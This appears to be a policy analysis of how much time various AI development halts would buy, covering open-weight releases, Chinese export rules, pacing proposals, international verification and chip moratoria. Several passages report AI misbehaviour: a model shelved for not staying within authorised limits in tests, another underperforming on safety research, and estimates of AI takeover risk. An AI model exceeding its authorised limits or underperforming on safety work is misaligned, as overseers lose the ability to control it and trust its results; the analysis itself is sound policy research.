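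Publishing also makes a model cheap to use, because any company with servers can host it and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of the computing. The developer gives up most of the profit, but a developer short of chips loses less than it seems to. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese startups struggle to serve their users and train their next models at the same time. If other companies serve the users, the developer can use more of its chips for training. Webster adds that DeepSeek's fame showed other startups how much an open release could help them find investors and staff.

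The Chinese government has its own reasons to favour open weights. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, the government sees them as a hedge against US chip controls, a way to widen the market for Chinese chips and a means of spreading Chinese technical standards in poorer countries. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) concludes that state support has contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models but is not guaranteed to continue.

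### Companies that changed their minds

A closed model is hard to sell when a competitor gives away a good one. Baidu, the Chinese search company, was committed to closed models until DeepSeek published R1. Baidu then released ERNIE 4.5 with open weights and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

Meta has moved away from open weights. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" that openness protects privacy, exposes models to more scrutiny and lets outside developers improve them. Meta later reportedly discussed replacing its largest Llama 4 model, which was to have open weights, with a closed one, and planned to keep the next generation closed as well. Epoch AI reports that by April 2026 the company apparently intended to offer open versions of that generation "eventually".

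For years, Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models while keeping others closed. It published the weights of earlier Qwen flagships, but not those of its newest, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The company has promised smaller versions of Qwen4-Max, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

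Baidu and Alibaba fit the idea that companies publish their weights while they are behind and stop once they can compete on quality, but Meta does not. It published Llama 3.1 405B, which matched the best closed models at the time, in the same month as Zuckerberg's essay, and turned towards closed models only after it had fallen behind again. Knowing that a company has caught up with the frontier is therefore not enough to predict whether it will keep publishing its weights.

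Alibaba's motive for keeping Qwen4-Max closed isn't clear either. It runs a large cloud business, designs its own chips and aims to have 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, so it can serve far more customers itself than Moonshot can. But it launched the model a month after the Chinese government proposed export controls on large models, and Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* describes the closed release as one of several cautious moves by Chinese developers.

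### How a halt would change the incentives

A follower that had just reached the frozen level would have a model about as good as those OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still selling, but the leaders would have better-known products and more chips to run them on. So publishing the weights would still be a good way to win users. A small developer would be even shorter of chips than it is now, because a frontier-level model would attract more customers than the developer could serve.

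Once the follower moved well past the frozen level, no company bound by the halt could offer anything as good. The follower could then charge customers for quality they couldn't get elsewhere, but it would lose that income if it published the weights and other companies hosted the model. It would also have more reason to worry about copying. The Manhattan Institute says the leading American developers keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. A follower that took the lead would have the same fear, and publishing its weights would give competitors the most useful access for copying the model.

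So on commercial incentives alone, open weights would probably reach the frozen level and then fall behind again, because the strongest followers would keep their better models to themselves. It also matters which company gets there first. A developer with plenty of computing power is more likely to pass the frozen level early, and it needs other companies' servers less. Alibaba fits this description better than Moonshot.

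One company can't keep a capability closed if another is willing to publish it. Suppose three followers reach the frozen level within a few weeks of one another, and each has an even chance of publishing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If a single government decides for all three, with the same even chance, it is 50%. Because most of the strongest followers are Chinese, whether they keep publishing depends heavily on Beijing.

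### What Beijing allows

Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop a company from releasing weights, and the government has considered doing so. In June and early July 2026, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Officials were concerned partly because Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to exploit weaknesses in Chinese software. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers would only have to file a form to release basic tools, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay off the public internet or inside China.

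On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", but he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster reads the speech as leaving the tension between these goals unresolved rather than endorsing open weights whatever the risk. Ten days later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a day ahead of schedule.

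The government then proposed formal rules on 16 October. The draft adds 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls, and its section on large models would require licences to export the weights and other core technology of the most advanced ones. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model falls under this section if it meets any of three tests:

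- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety

ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model that had passed the first test, since the largest training runs had used about a fifth of the required amount. Kimi K3 and three models from Baidu and Alibaba had passed the second. The third is vague because the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, which would cover a model only if developers had also trained it on "important data", a broad category in Chinese law.

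A follower's model at the frozen level would almost certainly rank in the top ten during a halt, so the rule would probably apply to it. The developer's options would then depend on how the model reaches foreign users. The commerce ministry distinguishes several routes in its explanation, which appears in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| Route to foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
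|---|---|
| Online service, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence, roughly as soon as the developer files |
| The developer's own servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Another company's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

As written, the draft favours open releases. ChinaTalk thinks it gives companies a reason to hurry, because the rules won't cover weights published before they take effect. In the meantime, developers have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases by 22 October.

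But registration also gives the government advance notice of a release, and an automatic licence is easier to withdraw than a published model. The public consultation ended on 15 November, and officials could still change the terms. The models Beijing has allowed so far, including DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, all trailed the American frontier when they came out, so they are weak evidence of how it would treat a Chinese model that was the most capable in the world. CNAS (2026) expects openness and security to become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier, since Beijing can't control what happens to published weights either.

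### Publishing a model without its most dangerous skills

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would make Beijing stop open releases. The most capable models need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity, and the state already watches the platforms on which dissidents would have to organise. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason to stop. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

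Chinese developers have begun to respond to this risk without giving up open weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Z.ai ran security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological ones, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm".

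The draft rules, which include an outright ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious code, can't explain all of this caution. Z.ai acted two months before the draft appeared. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and put the model on sale only a week after the draft came out, too soon to have trained it in response. The companies may have anticipated the rules from the summer's talks or had their own reasons.

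If the practice of removing hacking material from training continued during a halt, a follower could publish a model that matched the halted frontier models in most fields but not in hacking. That would preserve some of what the halt was meant to protect, but it is a weaker safeguard than keeping the weights private, because anyone who downloads the model can train it further. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, calls removing this material a good compromise but says no method can completely eliminate a model's risks.

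### When copies that nobody can recall would appear

The time until anyone can download a model at the frozen level is the catch-up time plus the delay before someone publishes the weights. If catching up takes 6.4 months, the illustrative figure used earlier, and the follower publishes 12 days later, as Moonshot did, the total is 6.8 months. If the first follower keeps its weights closed, the wait depends on how soon the best developer that still publishes catches up. If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing, and the best American open-weight model stayed about three months behind the best Chinese one, an American developer would publish a model at the frozen level after about 9.4 months.

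That assumes the halt leaves the American developer free to catch up. The Sanders-Casar bill would bind Amazon as well as OpenAI, so if the US halted on those terms and China banned publication, very few developers could release such a model. Copies beyond anyone's control would then appear much later than the open-weight lag suggests.

In each of these cases, a follower still has a model at the frozen level after 6.4 months and can keep improving it. But because the developer hasn't published the weights, its government can order it to cut users off. The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered only foreign nationals, but the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so everyone lost access. Beijing could give Alibaba a similar order, but other governments would have to rely on Beijing to do so, and Beijing could keep the model for its own use.

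A closed flagship can also lead to open models later. If Alibaba keeps distilling its largest models into smaller ones and publishing those, the smaller models will trail the flagship but improve with it. Once the flagship is far enough above the frozen level, a published smaller version could reach that level.

American policy could have the same effect. The Manhattan Institute proposes that the leading US developers publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. In return, they would receive an antitrust exemption that lets them cooperate on security. The schedule is meant to keep published models behind the frontier. During a long halt, however, the frontier model itself would become old enough to publish, and only the risk evaluation could prevent its release.

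## How much time would different kinds of halt buy?

Estimates of the time a halt would buy range from about six months to decades, depending mainly on which developers the halt binds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper that includes a draft treaty, gives three estimates. If the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A global agreement could hold for decades.

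The six-month figure for the time bought is the length of the lag, so it holds only if the followers keep their pace. Several proposals from 2026 dispute that condition or aim to change the followers' pace.

### The pauses of 2026

The leading companies stopped parts of their work several times in 2026, but never all at once. In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in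 tests.

The US government caused the most visible interruption, the suspension of Claude Fable 5. The host of ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* calls this the first time regulation had a real global effect on a company offering AI models.

| 2026 | What closed developers held back | What they released | Open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July | Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks | Fable 5 | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 |
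| August–September | OpenAI paused some training twice, Anthropic paused riskier training environments | Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | GLM-5.3 |
| October–November | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic postponed pretraining | Four Gemini 4 models | Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Followers kept releasing strong models throughout the pauses. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and posted its weights 11 days later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. But the pauses were too small to test whether followers need the frontier to keep advancing. At 15 index points a year, the frontier gains about 0.6 points in two weeks. If half of followers' progress depended on the leaders, a complete two-week stop would slow them by about 0.3 points, which is small compared with the four-point width of the 90% interval around Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap.

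The frontier also kept moving, because each company's competitors kept releasing models. Even with Fable 5 suspended, followers could still learn a lot from other models. The large distillation campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba drew on older Claude models.

Any effect would also take months to appear. A follower needs perhaps three months for a training run, and it may have gathered the data before the pause began. By then, other causes could also have slowed its next model. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was due in November and is late, but the sources quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) blame a new US rule on overseas data centres, which took effect on 19 November.

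Shelving a model can make the measured lag shrink. Researchers compare open models with closed models that outsiders can use, so when OpenAI doesn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, the public frontier stays where it was. The next good open-weight model then appears to have caught up, even if its developer has slowed down.

In a better test, all the leaders would stop for longer than a follower's training and release cycle, probably six months or more, while the rules on chips and distillation stayed the same. Nothing like that has happened. The 2026 pauses do show that companies can stop some kinds of training at short notice and that competition doesn't always prevent it.

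### A halt in the United States alone

After the employees' letter, AI Futures Project spent about a week working out how the US government could slow US companies. It proposes four options.

1. Companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers, which leaves none for training.
2. They must use at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish.
3. They may use AI models in AI research only if those models finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
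4. Outside assessors estimate how much risk each company creates, and the government sets a maximum.

Only the rule that all compute must serve customers is a halt, and AI Futures Project regards it as a stopgap. It also has loopholes. Companies could generate training data before the rule took effect, and their staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. Under the 70% rule, a company could have a customer use the company's model to produce training data, then buy that data. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

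The 70% and 25% minimums leave 5% of compute for making models more capable. The group assumes that the published safety research would contribute as much as another 5%. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that a company racing at full speed spends half its compute on capability research, and that progress rises with the square root of that compute. Under those assumptions, cutting the share from 50% to the combined 10% would reduce the leaders' pace to √0.2, or about 45%, of what it was.

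At that pace, the leaders would gain just under 7 index points a year instead of 15. Followers who still gained 15 would close an 8-point gap in slightly less than a year and then take the lead. From then on, each new capability would arrive at the same time as under a complete halt, because the followers would reach it first either way.

ChinaTalk is more optimistic about restrictions of this kind. It expects the United States to lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the one before. IFP's conversion of compute into months, used earlier to estimate the effect of distillation, can illustrate this. A 16-fold compute advantage equals a 13-month lead. If the United States used a fifth as much compute for development, its advantage would shrink to 3.2-fold, or 5.5 months. If followers could still close half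 the gap by distillation, they would trail by 2.7 months instead of 6.5.

The two calculations give different answers about whether the followers ever take the lead because they make different assumptions about the followers' pace. In the calculation based on Gan's assumptions, followers keep gaining 15 points a year whatever the leaders do. In the one based on IFP's, the lead depends only on how much compute each side has and how much the followers can copy, so followers slow down as they get close to the leaders.

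AI Futures Project's estimate that a complete halt would stretch a lead of four to eight months to about a year rests on China's dependence on American models and algorithms, but the group gives no calculation. Gan's model shows how strong that dependence has to be. In the model, a follower's speed has two parts:

speed = own research + δ × gap

Here δ is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks and so does the learning. If the follower's own research stays constant, and the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, then

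catch-up time = lag × ln(1/(1 − s)) / s

where s is the share of the follower's progress that came from the leader when the halt began. With a lag of six months, catching up takes 6.9 months if s is a quarter, 8.3 months if it is half and 12 months if it is four-fifths.

In Gan's full model, which also lets research speed up over time, followers must get 81% of their progress from the leaders for the estimate of a year to hold. Gan calculated that share from AI Futures Project's own six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, so it isn't independent support for the estimate. People who doubt that Chinese developers depend so heavily on American models, such as Nathan Lambert, should expect a shorter delay.

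The estimate also depends on the followers being short of compute. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. This is shorter than the lag because the model describes a future period in which AI does much of the research and progress accelerates.

A government might not use all the time it had. AI Futures Project suggests that the United States speed up again if China is about to take the lead, and Amodei's essay limits any slowdown to the size of the American lead. But Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that when she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody seemed to have a clear answer. She argues that "get ahead first" could become a permanent reason not to slow down. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United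 States is only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts". Somebody who believes that would probably end a halt well before the followers caught up.

IFP has proposed a looser kind of pacing. The government would define which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, and companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute to customers or safety work. IFP says capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. The proposal would buy time relative to an even faster race, so that time can't be compared directly with the time bought by a halt at the present frontier.

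### Holding finished models back

Companies could also keep building at full speed but wait longer before selling each model. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing because capabilities would grow as fast as before, but it says US regulation may be heading that way.

ChinaTalk uses the example of a six-month delay. If learning from American models saves Chinese developers about six months, getting every new model six months later would roughly cancel that gain. The balance between the two countries might therefore hardly change, and the American lead could even grow.

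How much time a delay in releasing models gains depends on how much it slows the followers. Suppose the followers now reach each capability level 6.5 months after the leaders, who release every model as soon as it is finished. The leaders then start holding each finished model for six months before releasing it.

| Share of the delay passed on to followers | Months from the leaders finishing a model to followers matching it | Months from its release to followers matching it |
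|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Half | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| All | 12.5 | 6.5 |

The bottom row is ChinaTalk's example, where the public lag stays the same but the real lead almost doubles. In the top row, followers publish an equally capable model about two weeks after the original goes on sale, and the delay has only given the leaders time to prepare.

Holding models back can also gain only a limited amount of time. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States closely at all. On that estimate, Chinese developers would reach each level through their own research 13 to 14 months after American companies, however long those companies held their models. The longest possible delay would therefore gain about seven months over the present lag.

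The estimate of 13 to 14 months adds Epoch AI's average lag of about seven months to the 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation. But IFP's 6.5 months is half of the 13-month lead it had predicted from compute, so adding about seven months mostly reproduces that prediction. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as IFP's assumption about how long a lead a 16-fold compute advantage gives.

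ChinaTalk also estimates that the American lead is about two months longer than Epoch AI's figure, because American companies already wait months to release finished models. If compute alone would produce a 13-month lead and the real lead is nine, then all the ways of following the leaders shorten it by only four months. Holding models back could then add at most four months to the lead, not seven.

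The whole delay is also unlikely to carry over to open-weight models. Developers can't distill a model until it is released, but while a finished model is still secret, researchers can change jobs, vendors can resell training environments, and someone could steal the model itself.

The closest real example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company has never put on general sale. According to the introduction to a ChinaTalk episode, the US think tank IAPS expects a Chinese model of the same level in February 2027, ten months after the launch, while a co-founder of Zhipu predicted one before the end of 2026. Ten months would be longer than the usual lag, which would be consistent with the restriction slowing other developers. But the unusually large jump in capability could also explain the delay, and Anthropic has sold a closely related model, Fable 5, since June.

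Withholding a new model from release can keep it under the company's sole control for longer, but it doesn't limit how capable models become, because the company can still use it to build the next one. Under AI Futures Project's rule about nine-month-old models, by contrast, customers would probably get a model before its developer could use it for AI research.

### An agreement that binds the followers

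To gain years, a halt has to stop the developers who would otherwise catch up. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes one way to do this, Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The ten-year delay is part of a recommendation, not a forecast of how long such a deal would last. In *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin.

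In the scenario, the two countries make their deal in 2029, pause development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Each country regulates its own companies and lets the other check compliance. The countries declare their compute, inspectors count the chips, and developers train models only in audited data centres. Other countries that have major AI programmes or help make chips eventually join.

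MIRI's stricter draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 could break the approval rule in 18 days but would need about five years to break the ban.

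Limits on training compute weaken as methods improve. Suppose the best model at the start of the halt took 10²⁶ operations to train, a hundred times MIRI's limit. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model fell threefold a year, developers could legally match it after about four years. If it fell tenfold a year, they could do so after two. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and their estimate of decades depends on those restrictions working.

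Research is much harder to police than chips. About half of the pretraining innovations that Barnett examined would have been possible with eight H100s, and MIRI's draft would let anyone keep twice that many unmonitored. MIRI proposes interviews and whistleblower protection, among other checks. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable innovations help only at large scale, a limit on training runs would make many of these discoveries less useful.

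Supporters of Plan A worry relatively little about hidden compute. In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. On this account, a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with projects run openly.

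The remaining 1% isn't negligible, though. If the United States has 16 times as much compute as China, and nobody else has much, 1% of the total is about a sixth of what all Chinese developers have combined. A secret project would struggle to gather those scattered chips. But it would have good research to work with, since Plan A requires developers to publish all AI research.

Counting chips may not be enough either. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as the number of operations used to train a model or the split of computing between training and serving customers, reveal too little to rule out secret development. Inspectors would need to know more about what the chips are doing, and much of the equipment for this is still at an early stage. IFP recommends a consortium to build prototypes, test sites and one fully verifiable data centre. AI Futures Project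 says that if an agreement came before the equipment was ready, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while.

Secrecy is less of a problem for open-weight models, because a developer can't publish weights in breach of the agreement without revealing that it trained the model. Hidden compute mainly makes the ceiling harder to enforce. Custody could also fail if someone leaked a secretly trained model, and no agreement could retrieve weights published before it began.

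Gan finds that even a well-monitored pause gives less protection the longer it lasts. While both countries comply, they keep adding chips to serve customers, and in the model their compute doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumed development on the first day would need 12 months to reach the frozen level. After two years of compliance, it would need only 5.74 months, so the other country would have less time to notice and respond.

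Deterring cheating then takes more monitoring, which costs more. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive to justify after 18.9 months. Halving its cost extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also carry out verified safety research, the original limit rises to 25.5 months. All of these are well short of Plan A's five-year pause. Gan's payoffs and costs are assumptions, so the exact numbers of months mean little, but the mechanism is plausible and would affect any long pause that let compute grow.

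A large stock of chips would also make the end of an agreement dangerous, because companies could immediately use all of the chips for research. To address this, AI Futures Project proposes an arrangement it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

Some agreements would do little to slow followers even if they worked perfectly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which China threatens war over American AI development. Under the resulting deal, monitoring would fall mostly on the United States, which has about 80% of the world's chips. Chinese developers could keep working, so the deal would be close to a US-only halt.

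Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems close to signing an agreement. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that both rejected Amodei's call for pacing, which the state newspaper China Daily described as a "self-serving bid for profit". Trivium's Kendra Schaefer thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. The two governments were due to begin a dialogue in November.

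Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says on ChinaTalk that in 2023 Chinese companies held models back for three to six months while regulators wrote rules on generative AI and worked through the first approvals. So Beijing could enforce a halt at home if it wanted one. Kokotajlo now thinks that American rules may have to come first. He told Lawfare he partly regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the two countries reach a deal, because good domestic rules would make that deal more likely.

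### A moratorium on new chips

A halt could target chips instead of developers. Under a hardware moratorium, governments would stop the production and sale of new AI chips for data centres. They would enforce it through the few companies the supply chain depends on, including the chip designer Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A leading chip factory costs over $20 billion and takes years to build, so it would be hard to hide. The main attraction of this design is that followers need chips whatever their country and whether or not they publish their weights.

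A moratorium would also slow the yearly speedup in secret restarts that Gan describes. If neither country could add compute during a pause, a secret restart would get faster only through better methods.

But on its own, a moratorium doesn't stop anyone from training. Developers would keep their existing chips and could move many of them from serving customers to research. By Ho and colleagues' figures, a little over half of frontier progress comes from better methods. If that part continued and the rest stopped, the frontier would gain about 8 index points a year instead of 15. A level 15 points higher would then arrive after 22 months instead of 12, and a level 45 points higher after about five and a half years instead of three. Those are delays of ten months and two and a half years, so a moratorium delays distant capabilities more than near ones.

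It would add more to a halt by the leaders. In the earlier example, the follower has a tenth of the leaders' compute, and that compute grows 4.1-fold a year. Stopping this growth added six months to the time the follower needed to match the frozen model, and 16 months to the time it needed to reach a level one year beyond that model.

The recent US rule gives some idea of how chip limits affect followers. According to a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, cited by VOA, the company's major releases could come more than a year apart, instead of about six months, if it lost all its overseas compute. Even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before, doubling the interval from six months to 12 would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, because each model would go longer before being replaced. Other developers rely less on foreign data centres. Zhipu and DeepSeek have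 been working with Huawei to train on its chips, and Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

Huawei is also the biggest gap in a moratorium that China doesn't join. It already makes its chips without the most advanced lithography machines, so restricting ASML and TSMC further would barely affect it. Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's, but if Nvidia stopped, China would be the only country still adding AI chips in quantity. The moratorium would then slow American companies more than the followers it was meant to restrict. It would be much stronger if China agreed to it, but the two governments would still have to find and monitor existing chips.

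### The designs compared

The table gives the time that each design's supporters or critics claim for it. The figures for the moratorium come from the arithmetic above.

| Design | Whom it binds | What still reaches followers | Time claimed | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pauses, as in 2026 | One company at a time, for part of its work | Models on sale, competitors' new models, ideas, staff, data and chips | No estimate; most lasted only weeks | Competitors also stopping |
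| US-only halt | Companies under US law | Existing models, ideas not yet copied, staff, data, and whatever chips US rules allow | About 6 months (Scher and colleagues) to about a year (AI Futures Project) | How much of the followers' progress comes from the leaders |
| Holding finished models back | Releases by leading companies, not their research | Older models, ideas, staff and data | Keeps the present lead or widens it, to 13–14 months at most (ChinaTalk) | What a 16-fold compute advantage is worth, and how little leaks before release |
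| Agreement binding followers | The US and China, then other countries | Weights already published, and public research under Plan A | A couple of years without global enforcement, potentially decades with it (Scher and colleagues); ten years in AI Futures Project's scenario | Finding hidden chips, restricting research or large training runs, and keeping both governments committed |
| Moratorium on new chips | Chipmakers and their suppliers | Everything except new chips | About 10 months for a level 15 points higher, 2.5 years for one 45 points higher | China's participation, and how far existing chips and better methods can go |

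## Is the time worth what the halt costs?

If only American companies stopped, followers would need roughly six months to a year to catch up. Whether that time justifies a halt depends on what people do with it, how close dangerous AI is when the halt begins, and how serious the halt's downsides are.

### What six to twelve months could be used for

Anthropic's delay of its next model is a small example. Freedom Bunker reports that no safety or security incident triggered the delay. The company says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by January. It has also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at spotting misuse.

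A longer halt would leave time for research too. Researchers may now spend months working out why a model misbehaves, only for its developer to replace it before they finish. During a halt, they could keep studying the best existing model and test repairs on it. The model could also help, though perhaps less than its other abilities suggest. Zvi notes in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. The main limit is that a method that works on the frozen model may fail on a stronger one, and nobody can check until the halt ends.

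Some useful measures don't need a scientific breakthrough. AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems to monitor others inside a company, avoiding designs whose reasoning people can't read, and giving a named person the power to withdraw a misbehaving internal model. A company could do much of this in a year. Protecting the weights better would also remain useful after the halt, when there would be more dangerous models to steal.

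People outside the companies could use the time to prepare defences. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues for making the most of what she calls adaptation buffers. An adaptation buffer is the time between the first demonstration of a capability and when it becomes widely accessible (The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*). Toner considers using these buffers more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

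One such effort now under way is the move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. After recent advances in code-breaking, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI, joined the US government in urging that the move be made quickly. In *AI #197*, Zvi was still waiting for details, but warned that new AI capabilities of this kind could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models didn't have a large lead. Replacing the world's encryption takes much longer than six months, but the organisations with the most to lose could replace theirs first.

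A halt doesn't automatically give defenders a longer buffer. The table tracks a capability 15 index points above the frozen level and starts with followers the usual 8 points behind leaders. It assumes that both gain 15 points a year unless a halt changes their pace, and that followers publish each model as soon as they finish it.

| Halt | Followers' pace during the halt | Month when the first model reaches the level | Month when anyone can download one | Buffer in months |
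|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points a year | 12 | 18.4 | 6.4 |
| Three months | 15 | 15 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Three months | 7.5 | 15 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| Permanent | 15 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 0 |
| Permanent | 7.5 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 0 |

A permanent halt leaves no buffer for new capabilities, because anyone can download the first model that has one. Defenders would have to prepare for the capability without having seen it. Even a short halt shortens the buffer for capabilities that don't exist yet, though a halt lengthens it for existing capabilities if it slows the followers down. A halt is therefore better for fixing weaknesses that today's models can exploit than for preparing against what later models could do.

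### What the risk figures mean

AI Futures Project illustrates the benefit of slowing down with numbers offered only "for the sake of example". Its example starts at a stage it calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. It supposes that at full speed, AI would outperform top human experts at virtually everything 18 months later, and the chance of an irreversible AI takeover would be 75%. It supposes that a careful regime that still kept the United States ahead of China would lower that chance to around 40%.

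That regime is the group's proposed cap on each company's risk, backed by safety cases, which are documented arguments that a company can go ahead at an acceptable risk. AI Futures Project calculates that a combined risk of 40% corresponds to roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. At exactly 1%, the combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months. If the regime stretched the period to 30 months, the same monthly limit would bring the combined risk to 60%, so the limit would have to be just under 0.6% to keep it at 40%.

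These figures are judgements by a group that says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. Extra time also can't account for the whole difference of 35 percentage points, because the regime would push companies towards safer designs, make them withdraw models found to misbehave, and let development continue whenever the case for safety was strong. If companies stopped training for a year and did nothing else, the risk would presumably fall by much less.

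Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to such numbers in general. Its two writers, who say they have no special knowledge of AI, have spent much of their careers arguing against predictions of environmental catastrophe. They want people to examine how a disaster could happen, and expect this to lead to less sweeping remedies. But someone who shares their doubts might still favour slowing down. If the risk at full speed were only 5% and the regime cut it by the same proportion, it would fall to 2.7%. That 2.3-point reduction would be worth a great deal if a takeover meant human extinction, but the harms of slowing down could outweigh it more easily than they could a larger reduction.

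### Whether to stop now or later

If followers keep their pace, the leaders can use each month of their lead only once. AI Futures Project would save most of the lead until AI is already doing much of the research. Moving too fast is more dangerous then, and the models available are more useful for alignment and governance work. This is also the reasoning behind the surgical pause.

Scott Alexander has recently defended a version that companies could carry out themselves, called "plan C". The companies that care about safety would build very powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they could, then use their lead to make it safe and release it at the last possible moment. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies that people who simply want to win the race have the same plan. He points out that both groups think powerful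 AI is dangerous, consider themselves the good guys and therefore accelerate. Plan C does schedule the safety work for when a month may be most useful, but the dangerous system has to exist before that work begins.

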